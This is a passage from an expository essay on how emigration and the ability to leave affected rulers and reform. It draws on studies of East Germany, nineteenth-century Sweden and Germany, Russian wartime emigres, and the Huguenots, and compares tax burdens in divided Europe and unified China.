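Landlords wanted laws to stop peasants from leaving, because they could not easily hold them by agreement among themselves when each gained by luring away the others' workers. Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, argues that nobles all over Europe asked for such laws, and that whether a ruler agreed depended on who paid for his wars. A king who could tax or borrow from rich towns, or draw on colonies or the Church, could afford to refuse. Rulers in much of eastern Europe relied on their nobles for money and troops, so they tied the peasants to the land. The need for the peasants' work did not protect them, because the nobles could now get it by force and the ruler needed the nobles more.

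## What did flight do to East Germany?

East Germany lasted forty years. At first it lost people through a gap in its border, then it walled them in and chose who could leave. Finally, it lost control of the border and collapsed within months. Its officials kept unusually full records, so researchers can use individual files and county data to test ideas such as Hirschman's safety valve.

### The gap in Berlin

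The Soviet zone of occupied Germany became the German Democratic Republic, or East Germany, in 1949. Its communist government at first let people leave, partly to rid the country of what it called "fascist remnants". But about 250,000 people a year went to West Germany, many of them young and well educated. In 1952 the government made emigration illegal and began to fence the border with West Germany. People could still cross from East to West Berlin, however, and by August 1961, when the government built the Wall, some 2.7 million had left, about 15 per cent of the 1949 population. At least three million had left since the end of the war in 1945.

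As rescue, this was hard to beat. The newcomers automatically became West German citizens, and they could look for work in their own language.

There is much less evidence that flight restrained the government. Turgot's reasoning implies that a government losing a quarter of a million people a year should have treated the rest better. But Soviet troops crushed strikes and mass demonstrations in June 1953, and later in the decade reform-minded communists such as Wolfgang Harich received long prison sentences after what *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) calls "farce-trials". The government's own experts warned that the departures endangered its plans for industry, and it responded by closing the gap in the border.

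East Germany's only mass revolt before 1989 came in 1953, while people could still leave through Berlin, and there was very little public protest in the 28 years after the Wall went up. This pattern also fits poorly with Hirschman's original view that exit weakens voice, which implies that people would protest less while they could leave and more once they couldn't. Fear of the Soviet army probably explains much of the quiet after the Wall.

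### Choosing who could go

The Wall did not stop emigration completely. Between 1962 and 1988, an average of about 25,000 people a year left legally, more than five for every one who got out illegally. Legal emigrants needed an exit visa from the state. At first the state gave these visas mainly to pensioners and to sick or disabled people, who cost it more than they produced. In 1976 the interior minister privately extended the policy to people with a "hostile, negative attitude" who kept applying to leave.

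East Germany let troublemakers leave as a deliberate safety valve, but this gave anyone who wanted to leave a reason to make trouble. The government responded by making it painful to apply. Officials normally rejected a first application. They showed applicants reports of misery in West Germany, or offered a better flat or job to those who withdrew. People who persisted could lose their jobs or university places, and the Stasi, the secret police, might watch or arrest them. Anyone who still wanted to leave after this would probably have kept causing trouble if they had stayed.

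In a random sample of 540 East Berlin application files open at some point in the 1980s, officials approved 29 per cent of first applications. Active opposition, such as protesting, joining a dissident group or contacting a Western embassy, raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, or roughly half. It also raised the chance of surveillance or prison by 15.5 points. The link between opposition and approval was nearly three times as strong among people applying for at least the fourth time, as we'd expect if the government was looking for determined applicants.

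The files also show whom the government wanted to keep. A professional was less than half as likely to get out as an otherwise similar unemployed person. Officials turned down medical workers, saying "the loss of a doctor or nurse" would harm the sick. People over sixty had about a 60 per cent chance of approval, against 25 per cent for everyone else. These are correlations from one city, but they are more convincing than usual because senior officials decided from summaries in the same files, so they knew little about an applicant that a researcher cannot also see.

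Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained to colleagues that political prisoners "are eating our food" and asked why they shouldn't leave. He had evidently concluded that some dissidents cost the state more than they contributed, like the dissident who pays 50 in tax and costs 60 to watch.

Some applicants gained concessions by threatening to leave, such as the offers of flats and jobs. Professionals were also less likely to face punishment for applying, presumably because the state needed them to keep working. But officials could make these concessions one person at a time, so people who had never applied got nothing from them.

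West Germany paid to free some East Germans, mostly political prisoners, usually through a network of churches. Perhaps one successful emigration in twenty involved a payment. The payments may also have given the East German government a reason to take more prisoners. According to *From "Stasi-prison" to the "Golden West"?*, 56 per cent of former political prisoners in a large sample moved to West Germany before unification, compared with 4 per cent of other people born in the same years. Prison did not necessarily cause the difference, because many of these prisoners had been jailed for trying to leave. Of about 110,000 East Germans jailed for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, an estimated 40 to 75 per cent faced charges that included an attempt to emigrate.

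Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, studied people the state had jailed for trying to cross the border illegally, using a secret prisoner database they rebuilt from archival material. They found that when an occupation's prospects improved in West Germany relative to the East, more people from that occupation were imprisoned than from occupations without such an improvement, as would be expected if prospects abroad influenced the decision to flee. They also used differences in access to West German television to examine whether people were acting on news of these opportunities.

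An earlier version of the research, *Economic Disparities, Emigration, and Authoritarian Repression*, gives two reasons for the pattern. When life abroad improves, more people try to leave, and the government also represses them more harshly. These two effects are hard to separate in a count of prisoners. But more East Germans went to prison as life in West Germany improved, so a better life abroad was a danger as well as a protection for people who were not free to leave.

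### The reform of 1983

In the early 1980s, East Germany nearly went bankrupt. Many Western countries had stopped lending to the communist bloc because of the crackdown on Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement. West Germany agreed to two loans of a billion marks each, on conditions that included easier travel and the removal of shooting devices from the border. The Soviet Union, which wanted an arms agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany to accept an international document recognising the right to apply for family reunification.

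In September 1983, the East German government allowed anyone with family abroad to apply for an exit visa. People cited even very distant relatives to qualify. First-time applications jumped from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, 65,200 more people left than would have left at the earlier rate. The government still chose which applicants could go. It hoped to get rid of criminals and opponents and to end the demand for exit visas.

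Lueders, in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, tested whether this worked by using the state's own crime records to compare counties with above-median and below-median emigration in 1984. If crime had been moving in the same way in both groups before the reform, a gap that opened afterwards is evidence of emigration's effect. Relative to the low-emigration counties, ordinary crimes such as theft and assault fell by about 9 per cent in the high-emigration counties, and political crimes rose by 43 per cent. Attempts to cross the border illegally rose by more than 200 per cent and accounted for all of the increase in political crimes.

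In the first year after the wave, border crimes fell by about 15 per cent and other political crimes by about 13 per cent, as we would expect if emigration acted as a safety valve. But by 1987 the large increase in border crimes had appeared. Lueders suggests that this happened because emigrants gave friends and relatives at home a contact in the West and a reason to follow, and because their neighbours learned that defying the state could get a person out. The government complained in an internal report that "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants". Petitions about exit visas later rose by about half in the high-emigration counties.

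The fall in ordinary crime is the weaker result because it does not hold up when Lueders measures crime per resident. Part of it may reflect a smaller population. The rise in border crime does hold up, and stricter policing is unlikely to explain it because successful escapes also rose, from about 800 a year to 2,300 by East Germany's own count.

Emigration was an imperfect safety valve, but it may still have helped the government on balance. An earlier paper by Lueders with the same main title, *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, found that the emigration wave reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, although rising demand for emigration offset some of the effect. This makes sense, because opposition groups kept losing members, and those who remained often hardly knew one another. A practised organiser could threaten the government more than someone caught trying to flee over a fence.

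Imprisoning such people might have been worse for the government. Steinert and Dworschak (2022) argue in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, using East German data for 1984 to 1989, that political imprisonment made protest easier. Dissidents met one another in prison, and having served time gave them standing as leaders after their release. That would help explain why the government preferred to send its opponents to a country where it could not control them.

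### The border opens and the crowds grow

The government had no such choice in 1989. That May, Hungary's reforming communists began to take down the barbed wire along their border with Austria. In August, 661 East Germans fled across it during an event called the Pan-European Picnic. On 11 September, Hungary ended its agreement with East Germany to hold back East German citizens and opened the border, and within three days 15,000 had reached the West. Thousands more crowded into West German embassies in cities such as Prague until special trains took them west. The trains ran through East Germany, where the authorities struggled to stop others from jumping aboard.

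People in Leipzig had begun to gather outside the Nikolaikirche after the Monday church service. Police violently dispersed a crowd of 25,000 on 2 October. The next Monday 70,000 came, and a week later 120,000. The party leader, Erich Honecker, lost power on 18 October. On 6 November the Leipzig crowd passed 300,000. Bleiker reports that by then about 10,000 people were leaving the country every day. Hospitals, factories and public transport were so short of staff that the government sent in army units, which could not fill the gaps.

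On 9 November the party's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, announced that citizens could travel abroad at once without prior permission. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall that night. The commander of one crossing had orders to pick out the "more aggressive" people, let them through and stamp their papers so that they could not come back. The plan soon collapsed. East Germany held its first free parliamentary election the following March.

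Hirschman now had to explain why exit and voice, which he had usually treated as alternatives, had grown together. In Hirschman (1993), *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, he acknowledged a more complex pattern and credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist of religion in Leipzig, with pointing out that the events contradicted his model. He kept the old account for most of the country's history, when East Germans had found it easier to leave than Poles or Hungarians did and the government had pushed out many of its loudest critics. But in 1989, he argued, the failure to stop the flight through Hungary revealed a "serious, and general decline in state authority", which suggested that the state might no longer be able to punish protesters either.

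The departures also stirred people who had no wish to leave. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "we're staying although we don't like it", or "you won't get rid of us". The government had spent years sending its opponents out of the country, so opponents who insisted on staying were a new kind of threat.

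In Gehlbach's model, easier exit cannot by itself explain the protests, because it makes organising less worthwhile. But people may still organise if doing so becomes easier or safer. In the earlier example, those with an easy way out would gain 0.2 by organising, so they would not organise if the effort and risk came to 0.25, but they would if these came to 0.15. There was good reason to think the effort and risk had fallen in 1989, since the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had supported reform and had not intervened when Poland and Hungary changed course. Gehlbach adds that East Germany's leaders may have become more anxious to keep people, which would have improved the bargain protesters could expect.

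In a 2003 article that Gehlbach summarises, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German counties and municipalities. They found that more emigration went with more protest where emigration was low, but with less protest where it was high. People may learn from a few departures that their neighbours are fed up too and that the state is losing control. Beyond some point, though, too many of the friends and colleagues who would have marched together have left.

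This upside-down U supports both of Hirschman's views, each over part of the range of emigration. It is weaker evidence about causes, because a local grievance such as bad housing could make people both leave and protest. That would explain why the two rose together at first, but not why protest fell where emigration was highest. Schoppa's prediction that governments respond best when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible could also be right, although it looks like the reverse of this finding. Schoppa was predicting what governments concede, while Pfaff and Kim measured how much people protested.

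Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point, an event everyone had noticed and could gather around without anyone organising it. He thinks people in a tightly policed country need such an outside shock before they will rise up. Research described by the Berlin School of Economics found that personal ties between pastors then helped the protests spread. These ties mattered most in cities far from Leipzig, where news of the demonstrations arrived more slowly.

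### The country next door

Exit may not have been the main reason East Germany had so little organised opposition before 1989. Joppke's *Intellectuals, Nationalism, and the Exit from Communism* offers an explanation that would hold even if nobody had left. Polish and Czech dissidents could speak for their nation against a system that a foreign power had imposed. East German intellectuals could not easily do this, because the Nazis had discredited German nationalism and many of them saw socialism as a way to atone for the past. Bärbel Bohley, a leading opponent of the government, recalled thinking that the Soviet occupation "serves us right".

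If Joppke is right, many of the critics who stayed would have been reformers of socialism whether or not others left. Hirschman's account and Joppke's predict much the same silence, so the silence isn't evidence for one over the other. Lueders's finding that the 1984 departures reduced later protest suggests that exit mattered, but it doesn't show that exit was the larger cause.

Joppke's argument also helps explain a quarrel within the opposition. Reformers who wanted a better socialism often regarded people who applied to leave as deserters. Roland Jahn, a dissident who had lived on both sides of the border, criticised the reformers for this in an interview whose title, *The Largest Human Rights Movement in the East*, is his description of the people who wanted to leave.

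East Germans who left had an exceptionally good place to go. West Germany was richer, and it gave them citizenship, so they did not need to persuade a foreign official to grant asylum. In a 2018 survey, about two-thirds of East Germans said they had had relatives or friends there before unification. West German households sent some 25 million parcels a year to the East, and people in much of East Germany could watch West German television. Few people under other dictatorships have had a neighbour like this, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from the case.

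Contact with the West could affect people who never left. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but the rules still differed between its districts. Stegmann (2018) compared places near the boundaries between more and less restricted districts, where people should otherwise have been similar. The less restricted districts received more visitors and saw more protest during the transition to democracy. This is some of the best evidence for the protection by comparison that Locke had in mind.

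West German money also influenced East Germany's government. It relaxed its emigration rules in 1983 because it needed credit and was under pressure from its Soviet ally. There is little sign that it feared losing its people if it refused. Other governments restrained it, as Gibbon thought they would, but through loans and diplomacy rather than the fear of enemies he had imagined.

In both 1953 and 1989, East Germans were leaving in great numbers and crowds were demonstrating in the streets. In 1953 Soviet troops put the demonstrations down, and the East German government survived for another 36 years. In 1989 it could no longer count on those troops, and it was gone within months. Flight and protest together were therefore not enough to bring the government down while the Soviet Union was willing to fight for it. Flight was probably not necessary for ending communist rule either, since Poland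 and Hungary were already giving up communist rule without a mass exodus.

The case that exit mattered is stronger for the speed of the government's fall and for what happened to the country afterwards. The flight through Hungary set off a crisis that the government had no time to manage, and continuing departures made the country hard to run. Unlike Poland's reformers, the leaders of a reformed East Germany would have had to justify staying separate from West Germany, and anyone they failed to persuade could move there. Many dissidents wanted a third way between communism and capitalism, but in the March 1990 election voters chose a conservative coalition that promised rapid unification. Pfaff calls this a collective exit from socialism. On 3 October 1990 the entire population came under West Germany's constitution, including those who had never wanted to move.

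## Has emigration weakened autocrats elsewhere?

Few people under other dictatorships have had a neighbour like West Germany to flee to, but many have had a government that interferes with leaving. According to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates countries' political institutions, 79 per cent of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' movement abroad in some way, against 4 per cent of democracies. Few go as far as East Germany did. A government can refuse passports to selected people or require an exit visa, which the political scientists Michel, Miller and Peters calculated in 2023 that between 30 and 45 per cent of autocracies do. About a fifth of autocracies have no restrictions at all, so their rulers evidently don't expect open borders to bring them down.

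### Losing workers or losing opponents

An open border may rid an autocrat of some critics, but he also loses workers he wanted to keep. Miller and Peters (2018) add in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* that emigrants still affect a ruler after they leave. They can help him by sending money home and attracting trade and investment. They can also endanger him, because people who have seen a democracy may start to want one at home.

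Sitaula (2025), in *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Those that relied heavily on repression restricted emigration more, as did those that concentrated power in a single leader. Those that relied on winning people over with benefits such as jobs or a share of power (co-optation) tended to let people leave. This may be because rulers who give people reasons to stay have less to fear from an open border. But Sitaula's measures of repression and emigration policy both come from V-Dem's expert ratings. Experts who thought badly of a regime may have marked it down on both, which would make the link between repression and emigration restrictions look stronger than it is.

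Authoritarian rulers differ on whether they want their opponents to leave. Governments of this kind in Latin America have often encouraged them to go, as Larratt-Smith and Leon (2025) found in *Controlling Voice and Loyalty*. But after Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, the authorities detained thousands and restricted the movement of people who might challenge the government from exile, according to the magazine Reason (2024), which drew on a report by the human rights organisation Freedom House. Belarus makes life harder for critics who have already left. They cannot register a baby born abroad, get the papers they need to marry or take legal control of property at home. A ruler can therefore make leaving less attractive without adding guards at the border.

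### Does it matter where people go?

Counting emigrants and seeing which regimes fell would not show whether emigration weakens autocrats, because the number who leave depends partly on how secure the ruler already is. A dictatorship close to collapse drives people out, and one that fears collapse may lock them in.

Miller and Peters avoided this problem by using half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each country, and where they would go. They based these estimates on geographic and socioeconomic conditions that the ruler did not choose. For example, if people generally move to rich countries nearby, the estimate for a poor autocracy next to a rich democracy would be high, even if the ruler had closed the border and hardly anyone was getting out.

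Autocracies whose emigrants would mostly go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more tightly. But where the model predicted a lot of economic emigration, autocrats were more likely to stay in power and restricted emigration less. This second finding fits poorly with Turgot's expectation that rulers would fear losing people. It doesn't quite refute him, because a ruler might stay in power longer by governing better to keep his workers. But it suggests that autocrats can usually tolerate a large outflow of job-seekers.

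The method removes the effect of the ruler's border policy, but it can't easily separate the effect of emigration from the other effects of having democracies nearby. People who would emigrate to a democracy may also watch its television and do business with its citizens, and their ruler may owe its banks money, all of which was true of East Germany.

Studies of single countries come closer to showing that emigrants themselves bring political change home. Karadja and Prawitz (2018) survey this research in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*. They report that emigration to more democratic countries went with more votes for an opposition party in Moldova and more political participation in Mali. Education abroad may have a similar effect. Spilimbergo (2009) found that countries were more likely to become democratic when their students had studied in democracies. But emigration during the recession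 that began in 2008 seems to have hampered political change in Italy, which was already a democracy, perhaps because the people who would have pushed for change had left.

The money that emigrants send home has no consistent effect either. A family that receives money from a daughter in Madrid might feel able to vote against the party that controls local jobs, or it might pay for a private clinic and stop complaining about the public one. Karadja and Prawitz report that studies have found remittances both helping and harming political institutions.

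### Sweden and the frosts of the 1860s

Most of this research is about ideas that emigrants pick up abroad. In their study of Sweden, Karadja and Prawitz examine whether the chance to leave gave more power to the people who stayed, a question closer to Turgot's argument.

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of Sweden's average population over the period. Most went to the United States, which let almost anyone from Europe settle. Sweden was not a dictatorship, but it didn't introduce full democracy until 1919, and before then wealthier citizens had more say in local government. Members of the elite repeatedly proposed restricting emigration, but Sweden never did.

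Poverty might make people both emigrate and join a union, so simply comparing places with high and low emigration would mislead. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for a source of emigration that was close to chance. Between 1864 and 1867, severe frosts ruined harvests in some municipalities and spared others. Some municipalities were also much closer than others to one of the two main emigration ports, which made leaving cheaper. Early emigrants then helped friends and relatives follow, and the places that lost more people in the first wave kept losing more for decades.

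Frost and living near a port might each affect politics directly. Frost, for instance, might lead a parish to spend more on poor relief. Karadja and Prawitz therefore control for both and estimate the effect of emigration only from their combination. Suppose frost drove out ten extra people from a village near a port, but only four from a village far away. If the first village later had more union members than the separate effects of frost and location would predict, the six additional emigrants are a likely reason. As a check, Karadja and Prawitz repeated the exercise with frosts outside the growing season, which killed no crops, and found no effect on emigration or later politics.

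Municipalities where the frosts drove more people to emigrate had more members in the labour movement from 1900 onwards. More of their workers joined the general strike of 1909, and in the elections of 1911 to 1921 they had higher turnout and more votes for the left. They also spent more per person on welfare, even before 1919, when richer citizens still had the greater say over spending. That early spending looks like a concession to people who might leave or organise, though Karadja and Prawitz accept that other reasons are possible.

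In Gehlbach's model, a better outside option makes people less likely to organise, but Swedish workers seem to have become more likely to. The most likely reason is that the option of emigrating made organising less risky. Employers routinely punished workers for joining a union, but a worker who lost his job could now go to America. Unions encouraged emigration, and there is some evidence that wages rose where more people had left.

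Karadja and Prawitz also looked for signs that American ideas were responsible, but did not find them in Sweden's free churches and temperance lodges. These had strong American roots, yet they did not grow where many people had relatives in the United States. A change in who remained could explain part of the result, since high-emigration places had younger populations. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the effect on the labour movement remains even assuming that no emigrant would have joined it had they stayed.

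### The dispute over the Swedish evidence

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), in a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, objected that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data. Comparisons between places would mostly still hold if the gaps were spread evenly, but if the records were worse in some kinds of place than in others, bad record-keeping could look like an effect of emigration.

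Karadja and Prawitz answered in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020). They reported two tests in which missing emigrants did not bias the results, and argued that the test Pettersson-Lidbom proposed contradicted his reasoning. He had also compared only places with the same exposure to frost, which in their view removed most of the chance variation the study relied on. Their results held up when they allowed for frost in more flexible ways or changed how they grouped regions.

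Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) then added an objection about migration within Sweden. A labourer ruined by frost near a port could have moved to the port itself, changing local politics without anybody going to America. He also thought the study overstated its statistical certainty, because municipalities that shared the same frost don't provide fully independent evidence. In this version, the link between emigration and politics disappeared once he corrected any one of the faults. The version published in a journal later that year, which Stockholm University (2022) summarises, is milder and concludes that the results are "not robust" to such changes.

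The reply came before both 2022 versions, so it can't settle the dispute. The Swedish result is plausible, and historians' accounts of unions and employers support it, but the clever use of frost may make it look more secure than it is.

Even if the Swedish finding is right, it applies to a country that kept its border open. Sweden's elite considered stopping people from leaving but decided against it. Hirschman's example of Ireland has a similar limit, since the governments that responded to emigration with a development plan had to win elections. East Germany's leaders, who did not have to, built a wall to keep people from leaving. Emigration seems to have been a stronger reason for reform where the government already had to listen to the people who remained.

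### Germany after 1848

Emigration may have done lasting harm in Germany. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, found that areas with more emigration between 1848 and 1854 later gave more votes to the Nazi Party. Where emigration was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi vote share was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. If one standard deviation in vote share were ten percentage points, the difference would be one to three points. That is modest, but any visible difference after eighty years is surprising.

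Earlier and later waves of emigration, which had mainly economic motives, showed no such link. This helps rule out that declining areas lost people in every period and later voted Nazi. The departure of ordinary citizens mattered as well as that of prominent leaders. A likely explanation is that where liberals had left, liberal newspapers closed or never opened, and social clubs changed in number and character.

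It is still hard to be sure that emigration was the cause. The authorities may have cracked down hardest in the places with the most emigration, which would have driven people out and also damaged liberal newspapers and clubs. The division into political and economic waves is also rough. Emigrants asked later why they left often mention a job or a relative but not their discontent with the government. If some of the supposedly economic emigrants also had political reasons, the contrast between the waves is less clear.

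The political scientist Justin Gest calls this kind of loss "democratic drain". In *Prof. Gest*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS), he argues that a democracy depends on the citizens who remain to sustain it as well as on its institutions, so resistance to an authoritarian leader can weaken when many liberal-minded people leave. Sweden's experience need not contradict this, because its emigrants were mostly looking for a better living and left behind neighbours who could still organise and could also emigrate themselves. The German emigrants of 1848, by contrast, included many of the people who would have done the organising.

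### Russia since 2022

Russia's recent emigrants resemble those Germans more than they resemble the Swedes. They left in two waves in 2022, first after the invasion of Ukraine and again after the government began drafting men in the autumn. The independent news outlet The Bell estimated that about 650,000 were still abroad in March 2026, according to The Moscow Times article *Around 650K Russian Wartime Emigres Remain Abroad* (2026). The true number is higher, because several popular destinations, including Thailand, supplied no figures.

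Even so, this is only about 0.5 per cent of Russia's population, so any political effect must depend mainly on who left. *Dispelling Myths About Russian Emigration* (Zavadskaya, 2025) reports on surveys by OutRush, a research project that follows the emigrants. Their average age was 31 or 32, and the earliest to leave came almost entirely from Moscow and St Petersburg. The first and second waves were about equally active in protests, volunteering and donations to anti-war causes, although many people had assumed that the first left out of principle and the second to avoid the draft. Both had deep disagreements with the Russian state. *New Russian Migrants Against the War* (Kamalov, Kostenko and colleagues, 2023) calls the departures an exodus of the "most resourceful and politically aware".

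President Vladimir Putin at first seemed glad to see them go. He called their departure a "natural and necessary cleansing of society", which plainly describes emigration as a safety valve. In 2025 he instead described those still abroad as an additional link between Russia and its foreign partners. He may have begun to miss their skills, but kinder words do not amount to a concession. The speaker of the lower house of parliament, Vyacheslav Volodin, has proposed banning emigrants from earning money in Russia, for example by renting out a flat.

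*Exit as Voice* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that leaving can itself express dissent when repression has closed off other ways to express it. Many emigrants may well have meant it that way. But their departures would put pressure on Putin only if he lost something he needed or if other Russians took them as a reason to act. The surveys can't measure either effect because they cover only the people who left.

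The threat of further departures may not give Russians at home much bargaining power. Swedish workers could follow their relatives to a country that admitted almost everyone, but Russians have had to go where they could get in. The largest groups are in Armenia, Kazakhstan, Israel and Georgia. Turkey welcomed them at first, then began refusing to extend their residence permits. Leaving Russia is therefore neither very easy nor almost impossible. Schoppa, in *Taking voice seriously*, expected governments to respond worst when exit falls in this middle range.

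Where emigrants settle also affects whether they bring democratic ideas home. Stanford CDDRL's *Migration, Integration, and Activism Among Russian Emigrants* points out that many Russian emigrants now live in other autocracies and fear persecution by their hosts as well as by Russia. Miller and Peters's finding is about emigration to democracies, so we can't infer much from it about Russians in countries such as Kazakhstan.

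Few emigrants seem likely to carry such ideas back in person. OutRush has surveyed more than 8,500 people, and fewer than 10 per cent of those who left had returned, according to Meduza's *Less sadness, more frustration* (2025). The real rate could be somewhat higher if people are harder to survey after they return. Most emigrants told Zavadskaya's team that they would go back only if the war ended and the regime fell.

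Russian emigrants can still influence people at home, and more than four in five are in regular contact with friends and family there, according to Stanford CDDRL. But emigrants and Russians at home are growing apart. Zavadskaya reports that Russians at home trust the emigrants less and less. She blames this mainly on the media, although people who know an emigrant personally tend to see them differently. About half of the emigrants in the six most popular host countries have stopped following Russian news closely.

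Family ties also give the Russian government a hold over people it can no longer arrest. Some emigrants avoid protests because they fear that a photograph of them with an anti-Putin slogan would lead the police to search their parents' home. Zavadskaya found this fear strongest among the majority of emigrants who had never taken part in politics.

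## Did competition between states make rulers less oppressive?

Some historians argue that European rulers before the Industrial Revolution had to treat their subjects better because Europe was divided among so many states. Gibbon held a similar view, but modern historians add a theory of how competition between states worked and a comparison with China.

### The case for a divided Europe

The economic historian Eric Jones gave the idea its modern form in *The European Miracle* (1981). *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (Mokyr 2005) summarizes the argument that states competed for taxpayers and for the best citizens much as firms compete for customers. A king who mistreated his merchants or weavers risked losing them to another king, so he had a reason to respect them and tax them with some restraint.

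The historian Walter Scheidel starts much earlier in *Escape from Rome* (2019), which Koyama reviews in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021). The Roman empire and China's Han empire both fell apart, but China reunited in the sixth century and nobody managed to rebuild the Roman empire. European kings gradually lost the Roman tax system and with it the means to pay for large armies. Nobles held much of the land and military power, and the Church had its own authority. Kings had to bargain with the nobles and the Church for money, and parliaments grew out of this bargaining.

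Scheidel writes that Europe's competing states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital", in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review. But much of his argument would hold even if nobody could leave. For example, a parliament can refuse a king a tax when none of its members can move abroad. So if a European king behaved better than an emperor, we can't assume the reason was fear of emigration.

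Mokyr argues that Europe's rulers failed to suppress new ideas because they failed to coordinate. Even the more tolerant countries sometimes drove out original thinkers, but they did not all persecute the same people at the same time. He doubts that competition kept taxes low, since Britain was one of the most successful economies and one of the most heavily taxed.

In 1723 the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave the country or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and the next king invited him back in 1740. The French writer Pierre Bayle moved to Rotterdam after the government closed the Protestant university where he taught. The authorities jailed his brother Jacob, reputedly because they could not reach Pierre, and Jacob died in jail.

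Rival authorities sometimes agreed on whom to persecute. Protestant Geneva burned the theologian Miguel Servetus at the stake in 1553, after he had escaped from a Catholic prison in France.

### Lower taxes under one emperor

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in 1750, against 11.8 grams in China. If competition restrained rulers, we might expect lower taxes in Europe than in China, which had a single government for more than half of the period between AD 0 and 1800. Silver may have been worth more in China, but the gap is similar when the three researchers compare taxes with the cost of bare subsistence. Taxes equalled 27 per cent of that cost in Europe and 6 per cent in China.

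Ko and colleagues explain this with a model in which rulers compete by force. People live along a line and cannot move. A single emperor with no outside enemy has no reason to pay for an army. If two rulers share the line, each needs an army, because the ruler with the stronger one pushes the border back and taxes the people he gains. Suppose the whole line yields 100 in tax. Two equal rulers collect 50 each. If each spends 15 on soldiers, their armies cancel out and the border stays in the middle, at a total cost of 30.

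The model also includes invaders, such as the nomads who attacked China from the northern steppe. People may rebel if they would lose more from an invasion than the ruler makes up for through protection and tax relief. If a farmer would lose 10 in an invasion and the emperor's army would prevent 6 of that loss, the emperor can satisfy him by cutting his tax by 4, which may be cheaper than hiring more soldiers. Two rival rulers already have large armies to fight each other. If these armies are big enough to protect most people from invaders as well, neither ruler needs to cut taxes.

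The emperor in this model restrains himself because he fears revolt. Nobody in the model can emigrate, so it doesn't test whether exit would restrain him too. It does show that rulers can compete for people by moving the border, without treating them better to attract migrants.

China had low taxes but was not free. Koyama notes that the Qing dynasty, which ruled from the seventeenth century, often persecuted intellectuals in what historians call "literary inquisitions". Although Chinese farmers may have paid less tax than French ones, scholars in trouble had no refuge like Rotterdam.

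### The Huguenots leave France

The Huguenots, France's Protestants, had enjoyed religious freedom since the Edict of Nantes of 1598. Louis XIV revoked it on 18 October 1685 and made Protestantism illegal. He wanted the Huguenots to convert and stay, so people who tried to leave risked life imprisonment, slavery or death. According to *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014), Louis expected to lose only people who were in debt or had no property or special skills. About 200,000 people fled, roughly 1% of France's population.

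Three weeks after the revocation, Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, invited the Huguenots to settle in his lands. He shared their Calvinist faith, and he also needed people, because war and plague had emptied many of his towns. He offered them abandoned houses, loans for starting workshops, freedom from guild rules and 15 years without most taxes. His agents met refugees in cities such as Amsterdam and Frankfurt and arranged the rest of their journey. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came, while most of the rich and powerful refugees went to England or the Netherlands.

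By February 1686 Frederick William had begun to turn away unskilled Huguenots. Brandenburg still welcomed a silk weaver, but not an unskilled labourer who could face the same persecution in France. The tax exemptions did not benefit the weaver's German neighbours. Prussia became known for taking in refugees while many of its own peasants remained serfs.

France's losses are harder to determine. The Huguenots took French trade secrets with them, such as special methods of dyeing cloth. A writer working for the Prussian king later listed 46 occupations they had introduced to Brandenburg, though he had reason to praise the king's policy. Many of the workshops the refugees founded with state support soon failed.

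Even so, Hornung found that towns where Huguenots had made up a larger share of the population in 1700 had more productive textile manufactories in 1802. The refugees might have gone to towns that were already promising, so he used the fact that officials steered them towards places that had lost many people in the Thirty Years' War. His study of 750 manufactories is good evidence that Prussia gained. France did not necessarily lose as much, because skills could spread to Prussia without disappearing from France.

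Louis could evidently bear the loss. In 1700 the French government collected about 878 tons of silver, against 559 in England and 401 in the Dutch Republic. Mokyr names him, along with Peter the Great, as a leading example of a ruler who competed for talent and promoted industry, but Louis wanted a Catholic France more than he wanted to keep the Huguenots.

Most Huguenots stayed in France, and the exodus did not frighten the government into relenting toward them. French Protestants had to wait until 1787 for legal recognition. The flight of 1685 is therefore strong evidence that exit rescued those who left, but poor evidence that it restrained rulers. It may make that restraint look weaker than it generally was, because historians cannot count an exodus that never happened because a ruler feared it and decided against persecution.

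Emigration might also have made some governments milder by removing people they feared. Hirschman noticed that many European states extended the vote in the nineteenth century while large numbers of their people were leaving. The emigrants included actual and potential revolutionaries, and he suggested that their departure made it safer to give more power to those who stayed. In Italy, places with more emigration had fewer socialist voters before the First World War. But Karadja and Prawitz found that emigration in Sweden went with more votes for the left, so this explanation can't hold everywhere.

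### Choosing a government by moving

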